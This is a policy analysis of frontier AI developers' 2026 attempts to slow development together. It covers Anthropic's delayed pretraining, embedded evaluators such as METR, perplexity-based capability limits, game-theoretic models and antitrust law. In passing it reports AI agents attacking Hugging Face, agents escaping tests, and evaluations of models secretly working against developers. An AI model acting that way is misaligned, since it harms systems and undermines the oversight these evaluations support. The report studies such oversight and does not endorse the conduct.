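The six-week delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's overall speed. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If progress stopped completely for six weeks and then continued at that rate, Anthropic would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks.

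The 14-day rule targets recursive self-improvement. It sets a minimum length for each round of models building their successors, and it gives people time to study a new model before it helps with research. Anthropic can continue using older models for research during those two weeks, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given. That loss is probably modest today, but it would grow if models took over more of the research.

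The hold on new releases is harder to assess. Amodei called the setbacks to internal and external launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which also notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months. Fable 5.2 had gone on sale three weeks earlier. Freedom Bunker relays claims from unnamed people that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than anything on the market. If that is true, the hold could be expensive, but outsiders cannot compare the unreleased models with those on sale.

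### Why Anthropic acts alone

Amodei attributes this to what he calls the race to the top, in which rivals adopt each other's safety practices because staff, customers and the public reward them. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the new employee to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

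This answers Hobbes directly, because a company that held back first would gain something as well as expose itself to its rivals. Its restraint would help it attract people those rivals also want. The mechanism works without an enforcer or a promise from anyone. It works best for practices that outsiders can recognise and whose drawbacks are smaller than the benefit of the staff they attract, such as publishing a safety policy. A six-week delay is harder to encourage this way, because a rival that copies it also loses six weeks, and one that doesn't can try to sell a better model before Anthropic's next one arrives.

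Mowshowitz sees two problems with the argument. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, so rivals may overestimate how much those values matter to recruits. He also says that Anthropic's strategy requires it to compete at the frontier, which pushes other developers to go faster while Anthropic urges them to be careful. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that it also gives Anthropic more influence to move its competitors towards better practices.

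Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the company would lose to rivals unless it closed the loop of AI systems improving AI. He also concluded that Anthropic would not pace frontier development on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. The November essay went somewhat further than that, since the delay and the 14-day rule bound only Anthropic. But both are short, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

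### Whether the training delay was real

Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer, argues against taking the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, outsiders may not know when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A LessWrong reader raised the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the pause would be an ordinary gap in the schedule.

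The prospectus, which Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, is the best evidence against this. It discloses that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A false statement there could bring lawsuits from investors or action by regulators, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that something was moved. Anthropic also disclosed the delay before the planned November start, so it did not simply miss the date and invent a reason afterwards, although it may have known in October that it would be late.

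However, the legal risk applies to only part of the later account. In the prospectus, as NDTV and Tech Trenches describe it, Anthropic gave protection against theft as its reason, and Amodei added alignment in the essay. The filing's wording also allows for an ordinary delay. It would be true if engineers expected to be ready on 10 November and the company chose to wait until early January for better security. It would also be true if the engineers could not have started before mid-December, as long as the company had planned for November and also had security work to do. An investor would have great difficulty proving which had happened.

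SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains, but that is not the same as inspecting a training schedule. Companies also have reason to list in a prospectus anything that could hurt the business, because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over later. Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. This warning makes the delay more credible, since few companies would invent a weakness just before selling shares, but it does not show how much the delay set Anthropic back.

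Continued product launches are weaker evidence against the delay than they may seem. Fable 5.2 had already been through pretraining when it came out on 9 November, so a genuine delay to a later model would not have affected it. The same is true of Opus 5.5. The launches do show that Anthropic's restraint had not yet lost it sales. It would lose sales in 2027 if the next model arrived six weeks late and a competitor took advantage of the delay. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, defended the launches by saying that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

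Anthropic's share price rise on the day of the essay is almost no evidence of what six weeks of delay cost, though critics took it as a sign that the delay cost nothing. The shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks. The shares had also risen about 24% before the essay from a low of $73.85 on 25 November, a figure reported by Profile. Tech Trenches itself notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy.

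Nobody has a comparable document for the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches objects that the essay gives no sign that anyone checks which projects use a new model, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as exempt safety research. Better reasoning about how models fail can also make them more capable, so some projects will be both safety and capabilities research. Anthropic could make the rule much more credible by letting an outside evaluator inspect the access logs and compare the planned and actual start of the next pretraining run.

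METR could not confirm the November delay. It worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, leaving before the planned start, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The delay is more credible than a bare announcement because part of it is backed by legal liability, but it is much less credible than a pause confirmed by someone with no stake in the company.

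### What rivals released meanwhile

Other developers kept launching models during these episodes. A launch during a rival's pause does not prove that a company took advantage of the pause, because a model takes months to prepare. Better evidence of how a company responded would be a launch it brought forward, or one it postponed to match the pause.

| Restraint | What competitors did |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos, April to June | Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, and OpenAI prepared a cybersecurity product for selected partners |
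| OpenAI pauses its best models and shelves GPT-6.1, late September | Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5, and Google began rolling out its Gemini 4 models in mid-October |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November to January | Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |

Meta launched Muse Spark one day after the Mythos announcement, too soon for the launch to be a response. Muse Spark was also not a substitute for Mythos. R&D World reports that it ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index with 52 points, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos had clearly beaten on Anthropic's tests.

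OpenAI's plan to limit access to a cybersecurity product is the closest example to reciprocity. In the week when Anthropic restricted Mythos, iPress reported that OpenAI was finishing a product with advanced cyber capabilities and planned to offer it only to selected partners. However, OpenAI had already started a pilot programme to give such tools to defenders first, so the two companies may have responded to the same danger in the same way without relying on each other.

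Google gained the most that autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. These launches overlapped with the gap left by GPT-6.1 and with Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining. Google showed no public sign of hurrying or slowing its launches. Chinese developers released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, regardless of American pauses.

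Limiting access to Mythos could be useful even if rivals didn't cooperate. By October, Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Because Anthropic had been ahead, the groups with early access had about six months to fix flaws before a foreign competitor came close. Delaying training to strengthen security gives much less protection if another developer is equally advanced, because Anthropic's security protects only its own weights. A thief could wait for a rival to train a similar model and steal that one.

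## Proposals and pledges to slow down together

A developer that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November 2026, gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. It can reduce that risk by offering to slow down only if the others do too. American developers made several such offers in 2026, but by December only one concrete promise had led a rival to match it.

### From Anthropic's offer to the July letter

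The exchange began on 4 June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company wrote that it was handing more and more of its AI development to AI systems and that recursive self-improvement might arrive before most institutions were ready. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

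Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes two conditions that Anthropic attached to its offer. The leading laboratories would all have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Anthropic cited the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. With these conditions, the offer committed Anthropic to little, because nobody could verify a slowdown in June and so no rival could have held Anthropic to it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine.

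On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of rival frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

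The signatures included 546 from Anthropic (about 9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3.3%) and 199 from Google (about 1.9%), according to a count quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Many people at Meta signed too, but xAI was conspicuously missing. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

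OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Their endorsement makes the letter stronger evidence than the February letter on military use, whose signatories were asking their employers to change course, but it did not commit either company to anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz thought the mild wording was deliberate and correct, because it allowed people who disagreed about the size of the risk to sign.

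The US government had already shown that it could hold models back. Nolan writes that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new systems under few clear rules. It had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But according to the experts Nolan cites, the developers wanted an authority that would apply the same rules to every company and verify that all of them had slowed.

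### The September essay and the replies

On 6 September Pachocki went further than the letter. He called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk.

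Amodei proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of its own staff.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
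3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping their restrictions on chip exports.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, as quoted in Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who voiced support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September.

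On the same day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been discussing safety measures with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Amodei's essay cannot have prompted the talks, which began before it was published. Lehane compared them to airlines' cooperation on safety. Neither Anthropic nor Google immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal, so OpenAI was the only public source for the talks at that point. The plan for a joint standards body emerged during this period. In October, Altman briefed OpenAI's staff on three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

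### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Fifteen days earlier, Trump had mocked the push to slow frontier AI and called fears of human extinction "a hoax".

The companies committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the Accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. The Accord covers Amodei's first step in a weaker form, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as a commitment to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that commitment with auditors who work off site.

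The Accord brought in Meta and xAI, which had made no specific promise in September, so all the leading American developers have now accepted outside examination in principle. But signing required little of them. It is also hard to know how free they were to refuse, because the White House had blacklisted one signatory and delayed another's product that same year.

### What the evaluators can see

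A developer risks more by letting evaluators in than by signing a letter, because evaluators learn things it hides from competitors and may publish criticism. Amodei had promised evaluators permanent, employee-level access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work on those terms.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings but kept the right to remove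 narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, is in the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more than SecureBio does and can publish without permission. Anthropic was also working with the consultancy Accenture and talking to Hugging Face.

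These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

METR's first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tested the arrangement. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic defended its heavy redactions of the supporting evidence by saying that the information could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the whole field to slow down. But those other developers most need to know whether Anthropic is holding back, and they have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

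OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators after the Accord. ITPro describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It can see training data, flagged behaviour and records of past interventions.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
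- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models while they are training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

OpenAI grants access based on what each evaluation needs, and this can include source code and unfinished versions of a model. The access is deep but limited to a defined project, so an evaluator may have to ask for wider access before following up something odd in another team's work, which an employee can do without asking. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says longer embedded work will follow.

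Mowshowitz concludes that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide. He is right that the access falls short, since METR cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models and an ordinary researcher there presumably can. Still, two direct competitors have let outsiders into parts of their work that no customer sees. Altman made his promise more than two weeks before the Accord, so the Accord cannot explain it, although it may have helped ensure that OpenAI kept it. A lawsuit by California, which accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, may also have helped.

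| Developer | Response to the September essay | Signed the Accord | Embedded evaluators known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the proposal | Yes | METR, with narrower work by SecureBio |
| OpenAI | Agreed and promised the same access | Yes | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, by project |
| Google | Hassabis voiced support | Yes | None |
| xAI | Musk agreed in three words | Yes | None |
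| Meta | Zuckerberg implied that no general slowdown was needed | Yes | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | No known commitment | No | None |

METR has a role at both companies, so if the two ever agree on a limit, it could tell each whether the other was complying without passing on secrets. However, METR may not be independent enough to arbitrate. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially, but developers choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to independence.

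### A waiting period or a ceiling

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each explained what a common rule should restrict. Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation. Developers would assess risks before training a frontier model, submit to testing by the government or organisations it licenses, admit embedded evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. His most specific proposal would legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Freedom Bunker notes that an official agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

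Even if AI systems could build a successor instantly, a 90-day wait between generations would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule 26. But the wait does not limit how much more capable each generation is, so a developer could respond by making fewer, larger jumps in capability.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers would stop at each of a series of thresholds until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman also complained that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories held to similar standards. They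 said OpenAI's September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

| | Amodei's waiting period | OpenAI's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Use of a new model to build the next one | Capability beyond an agreed level |
| When a developer may continue | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait | When it can show sufficient safeguards |
| What an inspector would check | Which projects use the new model | A score that means the same at every company |
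| Main gap | Each generation can be much more capable than the last | Progress up to the threshold can be as fast as before |

The proposals are compatible because a law could set both a waiting period between generations and a limit that no generation may exceed. Amodei's list also includes thresholds. But Altman and Brockman do not mention a waiting period in their statement, and OpenAI has not announced a voluntary one like Anthropic's. By early December, the two companies agreed that someone should set limits but had not adopted any shared ones.

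### Perplexity and its problems

OpenAI's thresholds depend on a measurement that every developer accepts. Eight days before the joint statement, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate log-perplexity, a tester takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually followed, averages these over the whole text and reverses the sign:

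log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, which put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Below 0.8, the company saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor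 to reading a model's chain of thought.

These scores are hard to compare across companies because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with logarithms that add up to −96 for each. Model A splits the passage into 120 tokens and scores 0.80, while Model B splits it into 160 and scores 0.60. Under a limit of 0.70, B's developer would have to stop and A's could continue. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, argues that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word.

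Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI measures its models on its own unpublished code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI could not share that code with competitors without revealing trade secrets, and any text that developers can see might end up in their training data. A neutral body would probably have to write the test and keep it secret.

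Perplexity also reflects only pretraining. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. A developer could therefore respect a perplexity limit and still produce a far more capable model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges this, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve.

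Despite these faults, the publication was useful to rivals. Developers normally guard such figures closely, and Pachocki accepted that his would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked him for sharing more than Anthropic had. No other developer had published comparable figures when the Hindustan Times covered the proposal, so this step had also not yet been reciprocated.

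### When mutual restraint can last

Game theory explains why a promise to slow down can hold without anyone enforcing it, and why it often fails. Suppose two developers decide in each round whether to hold back or race. Both earn 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If they play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the developers' position.

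Repetition changes the calculation. Each developer can hold back until the other races, and then race in every later round. Let d be the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with the current one. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Racing now is worth 5 today and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one therefore has no reason to break the arrangement. This is a more precise version of Hobbes's answer to the fool, that a cheat loses the allies it will need later.

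Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a rival needs two rounds to notice that a developer is racing, the developer earns 5 twice, and the required weight on future payoffs rises to about 0.71. If it needs three rounds, the required weight is about 0.79. An embedded evaluator who spots a hidden training run early lowers the required weight, so inspection can help restraint last even if the inspector cannot punish anyone.

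Recursive self-improvement also makes restraint harder, because the first developer to achieve it might end the contest. A developer that would otherwise give the next round a weight of 0.9, but sees a 50% chance that the contest will be over by then, effectively gives it a weight of 0.45, which is too low to sustain restraint. Even patient developers can get stuck racing, since racing is always the best response to a rival that will race no matter what. Public pledges can help patient developers expect restraint from one another, but only if they believe the pledges.

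### Two models of the race

Unlike the example, Fudenberg and Koh's model includes the danger that gives developers a reason to slow down. Two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A wider gap never lowers this risk and may raise it. The risk continues during a pause until safety knowledge catches up. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

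Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing with a strategy they call pacing. Under pacing, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause when they are only moderately ahead of safety.

If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can be stable, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. If it is high, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Patience and faster progress on safety both favour pacing, but racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can advance.

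In a simple example, racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, so advancing only as fast as safety raises profits by 5% a year. Both firms are better off pacing together if racing carries an effective disaster rate above 5% a year. Each must still resist the temptation to race alone, which is harder if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that cheating becomes more attractive the longer it takes a rival to see new capabilities.

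Under this model, launches during a rival's pause, such as those by Google and Moonshot AI in November, are not necessarily evidence that restraint failed. If those companies were behind Anthropic, they would be expected to race to catch up under pacing. Restraint would have failed only if they had caught up and kept going, and the launches alone are not enough to tell which happened.

Gan is more pessimistic. He models three laboratories that each choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever finishes early, and a catastrophe would destroy all their stakes. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to go from an AI that automates programming to one that outperforms the best human experts in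 every scientific field. They take 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interest, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%.

Gan finds that if one laboratory alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. A voluntary pledge about speed therefore achieves little unless it binds everyone. The White House Accord does not slow the race in his model, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. Forcing all three to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety would reduce the risk only to 53.6%. It would help more if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead and all would slow to the cooperative pace. Gan accepts, though, that real companies would not publish everything and that foreign rivals would read what they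 did publish.

Gan's figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he chose a strength of competition that would make the laboratories race at the speed he had assumed. If the period of rapid progress lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that speed.

The two models reach different conclusions about voluntary restraint mainly because they differ on whether a firm can respond to its rival's moves. Gan's laboratories choose a level of research and keep to it, so they cannot threaten to speed up if another one cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any time. Real developers can also respond if they know what their rivals are doing, so Gan's conclusion is too strong for companies that let inspectors in, though it fairly describes a pledge that nobody can check.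 Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion is probably too hopeful, because their model has only two firms and a disaster that ruins both. A developer that expects to survive a rival's disaster, or even to gain customers from it, has less reason to slow down.

### Do the proposals protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because the rules would hurt their competitors more. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei's plan relies on evaluators from a movement with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic, which would give the company's friends influence over the whole industry. In comments relayed by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that large developers can afford large legal teams and will end up writing the rules. He also says that Amodei gives no thought to controlling the officials who would have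 the power to stop a model.

The charge that these proposals favor the leading companies fits some of them better than others. Audits and risk reports cost money, so they burden a small company more than they burden Anthropic. A waiting period delays every frontier developer by the same number of days. A ceiling on capability would let weaker companies catch up with the leader, which the leader would not normally want. However, it would also stop a newcomer from overtaking the leaders, and they might accept a ceiling for that reason.

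Amodei replies that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company that wanted only protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. He has also applied early versions of some of the rules to Anthropic before any law required them.

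Others object that Amodei's plan would restrain the leaders too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such systems first, and because he believes developers can build them safely, a belief that suits his company's commercial interests.

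Hot Air's complaint about evaluators is the easiest to address. The ties it describes do not show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR reported how much evidence Anthropic had removed. But a developer that picks its own examiner will always face suspicion that the examiner is biased. Under Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing, the government would either test models itself or license organisations to do so. If it also assigned those organisations to companies, Anthropic could no longer choose who examines its models.

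## What competition law allows rivals to agree on

A government could impose a waiting period or a capability ceiling on every AI developer at once. If developers agreed on the same limit among themselves, they might break American antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to protect customers. The government might then punish them for keeping the agreement instead of enforcing it.

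### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the two tests courts use.

Courts condemn some agreements per se, meaning without considering the reasons for them. These include price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up a market and limiting output. Two bakers who agree to charge the same for bread break the law even if the price is fair. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If the bakers bought an oven together, a court might ask whether the purchase made their bread cheaper or helped them shut out a third baker.

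Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company may slow down on its own, and a rival that notices may decide for itself to do the same.

A joint pause looks much more like price fixing than like rivals sharing equipment. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, which a court could treat as a limit on output. If it did, the developers' reasons for pausing would not matter.

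Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from the developers. But a company's lawyers have to consider what happens if the court isn't. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

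### From technical warnings to a joint pause

A company can warn a rival about a jailbreak and explain how the attack works without revealing its prices or when it will launch its next model, and both can go on competing as before. If they agree on release dates, however, customers directly lose a benefit of competition, because neither company has to hurry to beat the other. The table applies this distinction to the forms of cooperation that developers have tried or proposed.

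| Form of cooperation | Closest example | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging threat data | The Frontier Model Forum's channel | Low | The companies share technical details and keep business plans to themselves |
| Testing each other's models | The 2025 exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic | Low for models on sale, higher for unreleased ones | A tester could learn about a rival's next product |
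| Common safety standards | The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Moderate | A standard can delay products or keep small companies out |
| Agreed release dates | None known | High | Customers wait longer for new models |
| Joint pause | None known | Highest | Competitors stop developing and releasing models together |

Developers have therefore cooperated mainly where the legal risk is low. This doesn't prove that the law deterred them from other kinds of cooperation, because the legally riskier kinds would also lose them the most money.

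The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures and standards bodies by the rule of reason, and those that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages. Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection for a pacing agreement. They suggest that a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

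European law also favours joint research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2023 EU regulation on how consumers are expected to benefit from such work, through new products, quicker launches and lower prices. This reasoning does little to support a joint pause, which would delay launches.

### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

In April 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement saying that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity threat information between competitors were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. According to Mondaq, the statement covers technical material such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them. It does not cover prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

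A version for AI could add jailbreaks, malicious uses of models and reports of agents escaping from tests. It would suit the information sharing done through the Frontier Model Forum, but would need to be much broader to protect an agreement on how fast to train models.

Guidance of this kind also has limited legal force. Companies can use it to see what the agencies intend to prosecute, and judges may find it persuasive, but customers and states can still sue. Only Congress can create an antitrust exemption, which lets competitors make certain agreements without liability. A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would currently challenge the plan.

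### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), the most detailed plan for a joint pause, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers stop certain work whenever a test finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in any frontier model.

Suppose Firm A's new model turns out to be able to attack a power grid without human help. The scheme has five steps:

1. A test for dangerous capabilities reveals the problem.
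2. A stops training and deploying the model and others like it. It also restricts access to similar models already on sale and holds back related research papers.
3. Firms B and C learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. A isolates the dangerous model and finds out why it failed, with help from outside auditors if necessary. All three firms strengthen their safeguards.
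5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it. They want a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive. Their scheme requires a trigger, unlike the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, demanded in a 2023 open letter. Felstead notes that no developer paused in response.

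In the voluntary version, A publishes its test results and B decides for itself whether to stop. The antitrust risk is low because B has not agreed to anything. Alaga and Schuett consider this version the easiest to introduce but the least desirable, because only public pressure would push B to stop.

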